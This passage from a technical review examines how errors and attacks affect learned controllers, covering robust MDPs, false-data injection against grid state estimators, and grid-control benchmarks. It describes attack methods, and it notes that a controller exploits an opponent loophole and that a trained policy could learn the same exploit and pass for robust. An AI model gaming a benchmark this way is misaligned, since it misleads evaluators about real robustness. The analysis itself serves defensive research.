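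In use, the policy succeeded in only 22 per cent of runs even with perfect readings, while the cleanly trained version succeeded in all of them. Malili attributes the low sensitivity to how people demonstrate the task. They steer the arm towards the can, so the arm's position shows roughly where the can is, and the policy learned to rely on that position. When the policy controls the arm, the position reflects only its own earlier estimates.

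Malili also added a constant 10-millimetre error to the policies' reading. All 15 policies that passed the preliminary checks followed the false position more closely than the input test had predicted, and eight followed it almost completely. The experiments were in simulation and can't separate the effect of low sensitivity from that of the training noise that produced it. But they are direct evidence that testing the policy alone can lead to the wrong conclusion.

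### How commands differ from labels

Physical limits can make the effect of an otherwise tolerable error permanent. Suppose the actuator in the scalar example can move the plant by at most 1 unit per step. At x = 10 the plant drifts by 1 unit per step, so beyond that point no command can bring it back. If the sensor reads 1 unit low and k = 0.11, a plant that starts on target passes 10 after 239 steps, and repairing the sensor then cannot restore control. With k = 0.6, the same fault never moves the plant beyond 1.2.

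An action can also cause harm that can't be undone, such as a collision, whereas a wrong label can be corrected afterwards. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* adds that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, which makes it hard to approve actions in advance. In the scalar plant, for example, a command of −1 leaves a deviation of only 0.1 when x = 1, but −2.1 when x = −1.

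Deadlines matter because the plant's state keeps changing while the controller computes. In the delay calculation, the best available command destabilises the plant when it is one step late. By comparison, a photograph's label is still just as correct a second later.

As on the feeder, many different commands can be acceptable. When x = 1, any command between −0.1 and −2.1 brings the plant closer to its target, so the difference between a command and an expert's is a poor measure of harm. Bronars and colleagues found that policies for soft, heavily damped joints predicted the demonstrated commands less accurately than policies for stiff joints, but completed more tasks. Commands for the soft joints were harder to predict, but errors in them had less effect.

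Unlike image classifiers, controllers that share a plant can interfere with one another, so they can fail together even if each passes every test alone. If two controllers act on the scalar plant, each with the ideal gain of 1.1, their combined gain is 2.2, and every deviation reverses and grows by 10 per cent a step. Bulusu notes that inconsistent clocks in distributed systems can also lead subsystems to make incompatible decisions.

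Finally, a classifier can return "don't know" and leave the picture to a person, but a controller may have no safe way to abstain. On the scalar plant, sending no command lets the deviation grow by 10 per cent a step. Repeating the last command is no better, because any mismatch grows at the same rate. On a plant that settles by itself, doing nothing can be an excellent default, as it was in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation. The designer therefore needs to know how the plant behaves before choosing what the controller does when its uncertainty is high. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* reports that robots and similar systems often continue under high uncertainty when they could slow down, look again or defer.

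### When feedback repairs an error

Controllers can recover from errors only because of feedback, although so far in this section feedback has mostly made errors worse. Suppose the sensor in the scalar example misreads by ε once and then works perfectly. With k = 0.6, the error moves the plant by 0.6ε. Each later step halves this displacement, so after ten more steps it is less than 0.001ε. Without feedback, the same displacement would have grown to about 1.6ε over those ten steps.

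Feedback can also tolerate commands that are consistently wrong. The intended gain is 0.6, and the loop is stable at any gain strictly between 0.1 and 2.1. The plant would therefore still settle if every command were scaled by the same factor, as long as that factor was more than one-sixth and less than three and a half. A test that scored each output as right or wrong would fail nearly all of these commands.

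Some learned controllers have a similar guarantee. *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (2026) analyses a controller that uses neural networks to cancel the plant's nonlinear behaviour. The tracking error is bounded if the networks' errors are bounded and an engineer chooses the remaining gains to make the loop stable. The assumption of bounded network errors is the weak point, and Recht doubts that it holds for learned vision.

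The scalar example can include errors that get worse as the plant moves into unfamiliar states. Let the sensor error be at most ε + c|x|, where c is how fast it grows with the deviation. Each step now keeps up to |1.1 − k| + kc of the old deviation, and this has to be below 1. With k = 0.6 the loop tolerates any c below about 0.83, so the sensor can be wrong by most of the deviation it is measuring. With k = 2.0 it tolerates only c below 0.05, and with k = 0.11 only c below about 0.09. (The small-gain theorem extends this kind of condition to more complicated loops.)

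Feedback limits the effect of an error when the loop shrinks deviations faster than new errors add to them, the commands arrive in time, and the actuator has force to spare. If any of these conditions fails, the error can persist or grow. For a learned policy, someone has to measure whether errors shrink, persist or grow, because the policy may behave quite differently in states its training data didn't cover.

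In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured whether a small error in one command grew or shrank over time in 12 simulated robot tasks. The error was about as large as the policy's typical mistake, and Goyal tracked the gap between the disturbed run and an undisturbed one. When the robot carried out the rest of its planned commands without using new observations, the gap clearly shrank over 24 steps in at most 5.5 per cent of the states in any data set. It clearly grew in 3 to 31 per cent, depending on the data set, and for most states the change was too small or too uncertain to classify.

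Letting the policy observe and replan at every step often stopped the gap from growing, but seldom shrank it. Most of the growth came early. On an object-lifting task, the gap clearly grew in 70 per cent of demonstration states when Goyal fitted only the first eight steps, but in 21 per cent when the fit covered 24 steps. The errors mostly levelled off, which is milder than the exponential growth in the worst-case theorems.

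A conventional inner controller can supply some of the missing stability. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a policy chooses target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them, the policy is in effect operating a stable plant. This is a reason to prefer models that choose set-points to ones that drive actuators directly. However, a policy can still destabilise a stable plant by reacting badly to its measurements.

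Bronars and colleagues saw this on a real robot arm. With stiff, heavily damped joints, the low-level controller was stable under smooth commands, but the arm could shake rapidly when a learned policy chose the targets. Across all the gain settings they tried, 21.8 per cent of runs ended in shaking when the policy issued 100 commands a second, and 5.0 per cent when it issued ten. They suggest the slower rate gave the joints time to settle before the policy reacted again.

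## Where faults and attacks enter a control loop

Most of the calculations on the scalar plant disturbed only its sensor. A control loop can also go wrong in its commands, its plant, its training and its timing, and a longer version of the same equations has a symbol for each:

x(t+1) = (1.1 + p)x(t) + u(t) + b(t)

u(t) = −k(x(t−n) + d(t))

Here d is the error in the observation, and b is the difference between the command the controller sent and the one the actuator carried out. A change in the plant is p, and a reading that arrives n steps late is x(t−n). Training sets the gain k, so corrupted training data or a badly chosen reward distorts k before the controller starts running.

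| Entry point | Symbol | A natural fault | A deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | d | A voltage sensor drifts | Someone falsifies the readings behind a grid's frequency control |
| Commands | b | A valve sticks half open | Someone alters commands on their way to an actuator |
| Plant dynamics | p | A vehicle's tyres lose pressure | Someone switches large electrical loads to disturb a grid |
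| Training data or reward | k | The recordings contain no winter days | Someone falsifies the price signal that an energy controller learns from |
| Timing | n | An overloaded computer processes a reading late | Someone delays messages on the control network |

The attacks on frequency readings, actuator commands and energy prices come from a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. The survey otherwise leaves out attacks on rewards, because a policy uses its reward only during training. That is reasonable if the owner freezes the policy before use, but a controller that keeps learning in service remains exposed to these attacks.

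Reading errors and command errors need to be considered separately because the relationship between them depends on the controller. With k = 0.6, a reading error of d has the same effect on the scalar plant as a command error of −0.6d, but only because this controller's rule is a straight line. A neural network can turn a tiny reading error into a large change of command. If a controller doesn't use sensor readings at all, false readings can't affect it, but altered commands still can.

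Schott and colleagues point out that a change in the plant alters what happens next whatever the controller decides, whereas a false reading does so only if it changes the controller's decision. The scalar loop with k = 0.6 tolerates any p between 0 and 0.5, but above 0.5 deviations grow even if the sensor and actuator work perfectly.

### Three models of the worst case

Researchers have standard models for disturbed observations, commands and plants. Each starts from a Markov decision process and adds an adversary that tries to minimize the total reward. The adversary may represent a person or bad luck. The goal is to find a policy with the best possible worst case, which is a max-min problem.

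Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model false observations as a state-adversarial MDP. An adversary ν replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), and the policy π chooses its action from the false state. The plant then moves on from the true state. The objective is

max over π, min over ν: E( Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ), where aₜ ~ π(· | ν(sₜ)) and ν(sₜ) is in B(sₜ)

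Σ sums the discounted rewards over all steps, and ~ means "drawn from". B(s) is the set of false states that the adversary may use when the true state is s, such as all positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a car plans a route from a slightly wrong position and hits a wall.

A policy that is excellent with accurate readings can do very badly when an adversary alters them. Zhang and colleagues construct a plant with three states in which the adversary can make each state look like another. The policy that is best with accurate readings then gets no reward, while choosing actions at random still gets some, because a random choice doesn't depend on the reading. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, although an ordinary MDP always has one.

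Another of their theorems shows that the loss of reward is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted false reading can cause. With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest one-step reward, but the total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times that amount. The bound is therefore useful only if false readings shift the action probabilities by less than about 1 per cent.

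The adversary in this model has no memory and always gives the same false reading for the same true state. This excludes an attacker who records readings and replays them later. It also excludes a simple delay, because the present state doesn't determine the previous reading. A modeller can fix this by including recent readings in the state, but the control problem then becomes much larger.

For disturbed commands, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define an action-robust MDP in two versions. Both have the same objective, in which π̄ is the adversary's policy:

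max over π, min over π̄: E( Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) )

The versions differ in how they produce the action aₜ that reaches the plant:

- Replacement: aₜ is the controller's command with probability 1 − α, and the adversary's with probability α.
- Blending: aₜ = (1 − α) × the controller's command + α × the adversary's command.

Suppose an inverter accepts commands from −1 to 1, the controller outputs 0.5, and α = 0.1. Under replacement, the inverter receives 0.5 nine times out of ten and otherwise a value the adversary chooses, perhaps −1. Under blending, it always receives a command between 0.35 and 0.55. If the adversary picks −1 every time, the average command is 0.35 in both versions, but only replacement produces the occasional extreme command that could trip a protective device. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push on a robot, and blending to a steady force such as extra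 weight.

Neither version represents a stuck valve well. A valve that sticks usually stays stuck, but replacement happens independently at each step, so with α = 0.1 the chance of losing ten commands in a row is one in ten billion. Blending can push commands in the same direction indefinitely, but at the same α the controller always keeps 90 per cent of its influence. Both versions also assume that the controller receives the true state, as does later work such as *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023).

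The third model, the robust MDP, is for uncertainty about the plant. Researchers have worked on it actively since the mid-2000s, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, states its objective as follows:

max over π, min over P in U: E( Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ), where sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

P is a complete list of transition probabilities, and the uncertainty set U contains every such list the designer considers plausible. An engineer could build U from operating records by estimating each probability and adding a margin, wider for transitions with few observations. In the basic model, the rewards are assumed to be known and the readings accurate.

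The adversary must fix P before the run starts, so the controller has a chance to learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action always leads to a good state and another to a bad one, but which is which depends on P. A policy that ignores its history can guarantee the good state only half the time. A policy that tries one action, observes the result and then sticks to the one that works loses only half a round on average. With γ = 0.99, its guaranteed total is almost twice as high.

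If P could change every round, past results would be no help and the guarantee would drop back to half. The basic model therefore suits a worn part or a wrong parameter better than an attacker who keeps altering the plant. (Grand-Clément treats changing probabilities as a separate extension.)

Robust MDPs can also be very hard to solve. For a general uncertainty set, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large problem. To make the problem easier, researchers usually assume a "rectangular" set. In the simplest kind, the adversary chooses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains.

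*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) argues that a rectangular set can be far too pessimistic when a few common factors drive many transitions. Hot weather, for example, lowers the capacity of all the power lines in a region together. A rectangular set would also include cases in which the weather changes to suit the adversary every time the grid enters a new state. A policy designed for these impossible cases may perform much worse in ordinary conditions.

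The models partly overlap. Tessler and colleagues prove that their replacement version is a special case of the robust MDP with a rectangular set, so designing for disturbed commands also covers some changes in the plant. It does not cover others, such as a falling tree taking out a power line that no command could have removed.

### Why the best attack is a policy

Once a controller's policy is fixed, an attacker can treat the controller as part of the plant. The attacker chooses a disturbance, the controller responds with a command, the plant's state changes, and the attacker chooses again. This is a Markov decision process in which the disturbances are the actions, so its solution is a policy that gives the attacker's best disturbance for each state. Schott and colleagues describe attackers who learn such a policy by reinforcement learning. These attackers need to interact with the controller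 but don't need to know how it works inside.

In the scalar plant, an attacker who can shift each reading by ε in either direction wants to make the deviation as large as possible. When the deviation is positive, the attacker should report too low a value if k = 0.6, so that the controller pushes back too weakly, and too high a value if k = 2.0, so that it overshoots further. For a given k, shifting the reading up or down changes the command by the same amount, kε. Many published attacks look for the disturbance that changes the controller's output most, but that criterion can't be used here to distinguish the harmful shift from the helpful one.

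An attacker may also have to plan several steps ahead. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy self-driving car that an attacker wants to stop. In their transition equation, each attempt to induce an action succeeds with probability α and otherwise changes nothing. The full version lets α vary with the state and action.

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker wants to stop a car that is keeping its lane. The attacker can try to push the car into either decelerating or parking, with a 50 per cent chance of success per step. Each attempt to stop the car then works 20 per cent of the time if it is decelerating and 60 per cent if it is parking. If a failed attempt leaves the car in the same state, stopping it takes an average of 2 + 5 = 7 steps through deceleration and about 2 + 1.7 = 3.7 through parking, so parking is the better route for the attacker.

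Suppose a software update makes the deceleration models easier to fool, so that attempts there work 90 per cent of the time. That route now takes about 3.1 steps and is the better one. The attacker's best move during lane keeping has changed, although the update didn't touch the lane-keeping models. A security test of those models alone would give the same result before and after the update.

The attacker's problem is simpler in two extreme cases. If one wrong output is enough to reach the goal, the attacker needs only an ordinary adversarial example. If every attempt succeeds, the problem reduces to finding the shortest path through the car's states. A fixed deadline makes the problem harder because the best disturbance then also depends on how many steps remain.

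Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the car's states and transitions exactly, but knows the learned models only through the success rates. Their example shows that weaknesses outside the learned models can determine the attacker's best move. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a real car, because it uses no measurements from a real system.

### Readings that have to agree

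Every model of an attack needs a limit on what the attacker can do. According to Schott and colleagues, models of attacks on observations usually take this limit from image research and keep the size of the change below a fixed ε. On a power grid, that limit can be too strict or too loose.

Suppose one line brings 100 megawatts into a junction and two others carry away 60 and 40. The operator's software raises an alarm if the readings for power in and power out differ by more than 3 megawatts. If an attacker may change each meter by at most 2 megawatts, like the limits on pixel changes in image attacks, they could report 102 coming in and 58 and 38 going out. Each change is small, but the readings are now 6 megawatts out of balance and the alarm sounds. Reporting 120, 75 and 45 far exceeds the limit on each meter, but these readings balance and don't trigger the alarm. Whether an attack passes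 this check depends on which meters the attacker controls and whether the false readings agree with one another.

Real grids run a larger version of this check. Control centres collect more readings than they strictly need, and *Security of State Estimation in the Smart Grid* describes how a state estimator uses the surplus to discard random errors. In the simplest, linear form, the readings z depend on the grid's state x (the voltages and their phase angles) through a table H that describes the network:

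z = Hx + e

Here e is ordinary measurement error. The estimator finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, the size of z − Hx̂. A reading from a broken meter doesn't fit the others and makes the residual large, so the software can flag it.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that this check can miss falsified readings. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, they become H(x + c) + e, which is what the meters would report if the state were x + c. The estimate moves by c, but the residual stays the same. An attacker who knows the network's configuration and controls the right meters can therefore, in the paper's words, introduce "arbitrary errors into certain state variables" without detection. The check was designed for random errors, which are very unlikely to have the form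 Hc.

The original false data injection attack applied only to a linear approximation of the grid's equations. The review *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) criticises the attack and several early defences for this limitation, and notes later work on the full nonlinear alternating-current equations. Attacks are harder under the nonlinear equations because the false data must fit the grid's present state as well as its layout.

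False-data injection also suggests a better limit for the state-adversarial MDP. If a learned controller takes its input from a state estimator, B(s) should contain the states that an attacker could fake with consistent readings from the meters they control. This set may extend far in some directions and not at all in others. The 10 per cent cap that Tjhay and colleagues place on each measurement is a rough substitute, because it relies on a consistency check but doesn't require the altered readings to be consistent with one another.

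Readings must also be plausible from one moment to the next. Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *ROAM*, let their attacker know the rules of the consistency check, but limit how fast reported frequency and power can change at generators:

−τ ≤ reading(t+1) − reading(t) ≤ τ

A frequency jump within a fraction of a second would expose the attacker, who therefore has to steer the grid gradually over several steps. This is another reason an attack on a grid takes the form of a policy. A rate limit alone would let a false offset grow indefinitely, so Haider and colleagues also cap its size at each step.

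One detection method exploits the attacker's need to keep false sensor readings consistent with one another. It repeatedly changes the identification numbers of the grid's sensors, so that a false value meant for one sensor is assigned to another and the readings no longer agree. A learned policy decides how many sensors to relabel and which ones. On simulated grids of 14, 57 and 118 buses, less than 3 per cent of attacks stayed hidden and the detection rate was above 93 per cent. Against an attacker that learned from the defender's settings, 2.6 per cent of attacks stayed hidden and the detection rate was 92 per cent.

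These results assume that the key to the relabelling stays secret. When Haider and colleagues simulated a leaked key, relabelling only a few sensors could let more attacks through than relabelling none, because mistakes in undoing the labels put some false values back where the attacker wanted them. They reduce this risk by recovering some of the labels with a prediction model that doesn't use the key.

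All of these checks need surplus readings and a good model of the network, which a transmission grid usually has. A learned voltage controller on a distribution feeder may have neither, since it may read only a few local sensors and the distributor often lacks an accurate model of the wiring. An attacker may then only have to keep a false reading within what looks normal for that one sensor, which is a much weaker constraint.

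### The least-studied entry points

Both surveys of reinforcement learning counted earlier include few attacks on commands. Among the other entry points, 14 of the 24 papers in Wu and colleagues' table cover attacks on the state, eight cover attacks on the reward and four cover attacks on the model itself, with some papers in more than one group.

The figure for the state hides another gap because it combines false observations with changes to the plant. Wu and colleagues describe four of the 14 papers as manipulating the environment, mainly to corrupt what a policy learns. The table therefore includes little research on deliberately disturbing a plant after training, which is also the area Bulusu rated as least covered. The theory is more developed, with two decades of work on robust MDPs, and Schott and colleagues devote a whole branch of their classification to attacks on the dynamics.

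Timing is the least covered of the five. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Schott and colleagues have a category for it. The closest entry in Wu and colleagues' table is an attack that delays or withholds rewards during training, rather than delaying readings or commands. It reduced a game-playing policy to nearly random performance.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) vary the timing of attacks in *ARB4WM*. Across 20 simulated robot and control tasks, early or frequent disturbances did the most harm. They present the benchmark as a tool for industrial control, but it disturbs only camera images, under a pixel-style limit, and every observation arrives on time. Power engineers, by contrast, treat late data as a routine problem. If the control centre doesn't acknowledge the key within 50 milliseconds, Haider and colleagues' system resends it by another route and switches to its prediction model.

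## Tests of learned controllers on simulated power grids

Researchers have tried several of these disturbances on learned controllers for transmission grids, mostly in congestion management, the job of rerouting power before lines overload. A high-voltage line that carries too much current heats up, and automatic protection disconnects it if the overload lasts. Its power then moves to other lines. Engineers estimate how much each one picks up with a simple formula:

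new flow = old flow + L × flow on the lost line

The factor L depends on the layout of the network and differs for every pair of lines. If a line carrying 50 megawatts trips, and L is 0.4 for a neighbour carrying 70, the neighbour ends up carrying 90. If the neighbour can carry only 80, it may trip next, and a chain of such failures can black out a region.

Operators can reduce the load on a line by paying some generators to produce more and others less (redispatching), or by cutting back wind and solar output. Both are expensive (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026, *Learning to Run Power Networks*). It is cheaper to reroute power by switching, which means opening a line or splitting a substation so that the lines meeting there no longer all connect to one another. But the number of options makes switching difficult. For a test grid with 14 substations, de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025),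 in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, count 178 single switching actions and about 390 billion possible layouts.

Much of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that typically advances in five-minute steps. At each step, a policy receives the grid's layout, the load on every line, and current generation and demand, and it can act or do nothing. A blackout ends the run. Grid2Op is also the platform for Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions held every year from 2019 to 2023. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that they designed the challenge to encourage reinforcement learning for grid operation.

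Tjhay and colleagues cite attacks on learned grid controllers by Zheng and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, both from 2021. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Omnes and colleagues also trained policies against an adversary in 2021, to help the policies cope with line outages.

### Three disturbances on one policy

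Tjhay and colleagues disturbed a single policy in three ways, which allows a direct comparison between kinds of attack. The policy was a "curriculum agent", which learns in stages. It ran the IEEE 14-bus grid, a small standard test network, for 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or four simulated weeks. The disturbances changed only the readings that reached the policy, while the simulated grid continued from its true state, as in the state-adversarial MDP.

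One disturbance used random faults to represent natural causes. Another was a gradient attack, a method from image research. At each step, it looks for the small change to the readings that would most affect the policy's immediate choice, and it can alter each reading by at most 10 per cent. The third was an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, so it could learn from the outcomes of whole runs which false readings did the most harm.

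| Measure | Gradient attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, compared with normal | Above 90% | Below 30% |
| Steps survived, compared with normal | Above 90% | Below 30% |
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 1.7 | 53.4 |

This policy would have seemed robust if tested with only the gradient attack. That attack changed 1.7 decisions per 1,000 steps, or about 14 in a full four-week run, and the grid mostly kept operating. The trained attacker changed decisions about 31 times as often.

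A gradient attack rates a false reading by its effect on the controller's next decision, but most decisions on a grid hardly matter, so this is a poor guide to harm. Zetto and colleagues report that L2RPN solutions since 2019 have used a threshold below which the controller does nothing. De Mol and colleagues set theirs at 95 per cent of a line's limit. Suppose a line is at 105 per cent of its limit, but its reading is 10 per cent too low and shows 94.5 per cent. If the threshold rule relies on that reading, the controller does nothing while the overload continues. The false reading is within the gradient attack's cap, but an attack that only looks for changes in the neural network's output could easily miss it, because the threshold is a separate rule outside the network.

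The trained attacker learned from whole runs and was also exempt from the 10 per cent cap, so it could replace readings with zeros or very large numbers. Tjhay and colleagues didn't run the two attackers under the same limits, so their figures don't show how much of the damage came from larger changes and how much from better timing. In a real control room, a state estimator might catch some of the larger changes because they wouldn't agree with the readings around them.

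The per-step attack borrowed from computer vision made this policy look less vulnerable than it is. To test whether planning ahead explains the difference, someone would have to retrain the attacker with its changes limited to 10 per cent.

The result may also depend on the policy. Zetto and colleagues trained their own curriculum agent on the 14-bus grid. Without an attack on its readings, it survived about 51 per cent of the steps, while their best controller survived 98 per cent. A stronger controller might withstand false readings better, or it might be more vulnerable to them because it relies more on its readings.

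### What the scores measure

Tjhay and colleagues score policies on lost reward, survival time, how far their actions change (which they call stability) and recovery (their measure of resilience). An example with invented numbers shows why recovery needs its own score. Two policies each normally earn 100 points a step, and both receive false readings for one hour, or 12 steps. Policy A drops to 60 points and is back to normal three steps after the readings are correct again. Policy B drops only to 80, but it has switched the grid into a poor layout and stays at 80 for another two days. Policy A loses 15 × 40 = 600 points in total and policy B loses 588 × 20 = 11,760, yet B would look more robust if we compared only their lowest scores.

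In real tests too, a result can be better on one measure and worse on another. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) compared two gradient attacks on a voltage controller, and the attack that reduced reward less caused many more voltage violations. In the challenge that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, their controller completed 184 of 208 week-long runs in the validation phase, with a score of 72.93, and 189 of 208 in the final phase, with a score of 64.39. They haven't isolated why it completed more runs but scored worse.

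The organisers of that challenge are trying to turn such measures into a standard procedure. AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. According to Bessa's *AINETUS*, it runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, and its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT. Bessa coordinates the project and is one of the three researchers behind the 14-bus study. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's evaluation protocol has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with simulated cyberattacks and failures in each domain. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns.

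Some of the indicators measure human factors, such as operators' workload and trust in the system, because the project mostly treats AI as an assistant that recommends actions to staff. A changed action is then only a changed recommendation, and the harm it does depends on whether the operator notices. None of the simulated runs described here includes an operator who could reject a bad action.

### The 2026 challenge and its attack rule

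INESC TEC's *AI Competitions* announced three AI4REALNET contests for 2026, one in each of the project's fields. The grid contest used a 118-bus network with 186 lines and 62 generators, and each run lasted one simulated week. A line tripped if it was overloaded for more than three steps in a row, or immediately if its load exceeded twice its limit. An automated opponent disconnected lines without warning, choosing from 22 lines in three regions.

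The score combines two parts, each between −100 and 100:

score = 0.8 × operation score + 0.2 × low-carbon score

The operation score falls as costs rise, and a blackout is very costly. A controller that does nothing gets an operation score of 0. The low-carbon score rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a controller with no learned decision rule. When an overload threatens, it lists candidate actions. Some come from a stored library of 907 substation layouts that relieved stressed grids in earlier simulations, and others from optimisation programs that adjust generators and batteries. The controller simulates each candidate ten minutes ahead, assuming no further action, and gives the result a penalty that rises steeply with overloads. It picks the candidate with the lowest penalty, then adds actions from other regions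 if they lower the penalty further.

This entry was among the top five on the validation leaderboard. Krame Kadurha and colleagues don't give its exact rank, but they mention that one of the other four scored lower, so it came fourth or better. They report the other four controllers' computing times (between 6,744 and 57,763 seconds, compared with 17,384 for their own) but not how those controllers worked, so it is unclear from their paper whether a learned controller did better.

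To find out which parts of their own controller mattered, they removed one at a time and repeated the same 764 local scenarios.

| Controller | Runs completed, out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Complete controller | 706 |
| Without an existing optimiser for generators and batteries | 631 |
| Without deliberately opening one line per region | 679 |
| Without its own optimisation program | 682 |
| Without a longer look-ahead during overloads | 688 |
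| Without preparing for scheduled outages | 689 |
| Doing nothing at all | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |

The controller deliberately opens lines to exploit a rule of the benchmark. In each region, the opponent waits an average of 30 hours between attacks and then picks a line, favouring heavily loaded ones. But it cancels the attack if any of the region's attackable lines is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever the grid is calm enough. This reduced the number of attacks across the 764 runs from 2,378, or about three per run, to 62.

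Without the trick, the controller completed only 27 fewer runs overall, so the rest of the controller handled most of those extra attacks. The test slightly understates the trick's value, because the controller still avoided reconnecting lines that happened to be out. The difference of 27 is a net figure, as the controller succeeded only with the trick in 60 scenarios and only without it in 33. A plausible reason for some of the 33 failures with the trick is that an open line leaves the grid with fewer paths for its power.

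Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that the attack counts measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack, and that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the missing one. Real lightning can also strike a region where a line is already down.

The same rule distorts results for controllers that aren't designed to exploit it. A controller that only reconnected lines completed fewer runs than one that did nothing, and faced 3,513 attacks where the other faced 1,226. Reconnecting a line is normally sensible, but here it also made the region attackable again. Anyone who compared only the number of completed runs might conclude that reconnecting lines is a bad idea.

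Fixed opponents are a more serious problem for learned controllers. The people who built this controller found the loophole by reading the rules, and published it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator could find it by trial and error, since opening those lines brings fewer attacks and so more reward. Its designers might then mistake a high survival rate for robustness. An opponent without loopholes can still be too predictable. The one that de Mol and colleagues use on the 14-bus grid picks at random from the same four lines and always cuts a line for four hours, so a policy could do well by preparing for those four outages alone.

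As a remedy, Krame Kadurha and colleagues suggest an attacker with its own objective and resources, which adapts its timing and targets to the controller. This would make grid contests more like the test with a trained attacker on the 14-bus grid, except that the attacker would cut lines instead of altering readings. A single trained attacker can miss some of a controller's weaknesses, so a benchmark would need several attackers and would have to keep some hidden from entrants until the final test.

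### How much learning adds

If a controller without a learned rule can place that high, accepting the risks of a learned one needs more justification. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried three learned components. The first proposed extra candidate actions, and they detected no benefit from it. The second ranked the candidates and at best matched their hand-written ranking. The third chose actions directly, without simulating the alternatives, and did worse after training than before.

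They also trained models to predict whether a candidate would keep the grid running through an outage 40 to 200 steps later. These models scored 0.57 to 0.61 at ranking the candidates, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They note that all these results apply only to the models and data they tried. A team with more experience of reinforcement learning might have done better.

Zetto and colleagues gave learning a larger role. Their best controller on the 14-bus grid combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and uses most of its computation on the promising ones.

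| Controller on the 14-bus grid | Average steps survived, out of 8,064 |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 847 |
| Curriculum agent | 4,130 |
| Best policy that acts without searching ahead | 7,403 |
| Tree search, original reward | 7,486 |
| Tree search, simple reward for surviving | 7,937 |

Much of this success seems to come from the search. Without the network guiding the search, the controller still survived 7,220 steps, only 266 fewer than the standard version. That variant was still trained for millions of steps, so it doesn't show that learning is unnecessary. The largest improvement to the tree search came from a simpler reward. The figures for the unguided variant and the last three controllers in the table are peaks, which make the controllers look better than averages over the later stages of training would.

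De Mol and colleagues found evidence in favor of learning. In their design, regional controllers each propose an action and a coordinator chooses among the proposals. Coordinators with hand-written rules worked well on a 5-bus grid, but on larger networks they did worse than one trained by reinforcement learning. Hand-written rules may become inadequate as a grid gets more complicated, though their largest network had only 14 buses and the simulation-based controller handled a 118-bus grid without a learned rule.

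The usual argument for learning is speed, since a trained policy can respond almost at once, while a search has to simulate its options first. This hardly matters on a grid with 118 buses. In the challenge, 99 per cent of the search's decisions took less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest took 10.2, with five minutes available. But Krame Kadurha and colleagues estimate that the computation grows with the number of buses to the power 1.5, so a national grid with 5,000 buses would need about 276 times as much. A 0.77-second decision would then take three and a half minutes, and the slowest about 47 minutes. Faster computers and parallel simulation would shorten these times, while a longer list of candidates would lengthen them. The speed of learned policies may well be useful on real grids, even though tests on these small grids can't show it.

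Search may not protect a controller from false readings. The controller in the 2026 challenge starts every simulation from what it observes, so a false reading would make its forecast for every candidate action wrong. It could then approve actions that are unsafe for the real grid. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested this controller against lost lines but not false readings, while Tjhay and colleagues falsified the readings of a learned policy. Finding out which type of controller is more robust would require testing both under both disturbances.

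Such a comparison would also need many runs. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) tests its controller on five unseen one-week episodes per grid. A controller that fails in one week out of ten would still get through all five weeks 59 per cent of the time. Ten runs aren't enough either. During the 2026 challenge, Krame Kadurha and colleagues used ten scenarios to compare two choices of lines to keep open, and the new choice scored 16.5 points higher. They adopted it, but their score on the 208 validation scenarios rose by only 0.78, which is within the noise. In the next comparison, the new choice scored 4.2 points lower.

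### What the simulators leave out

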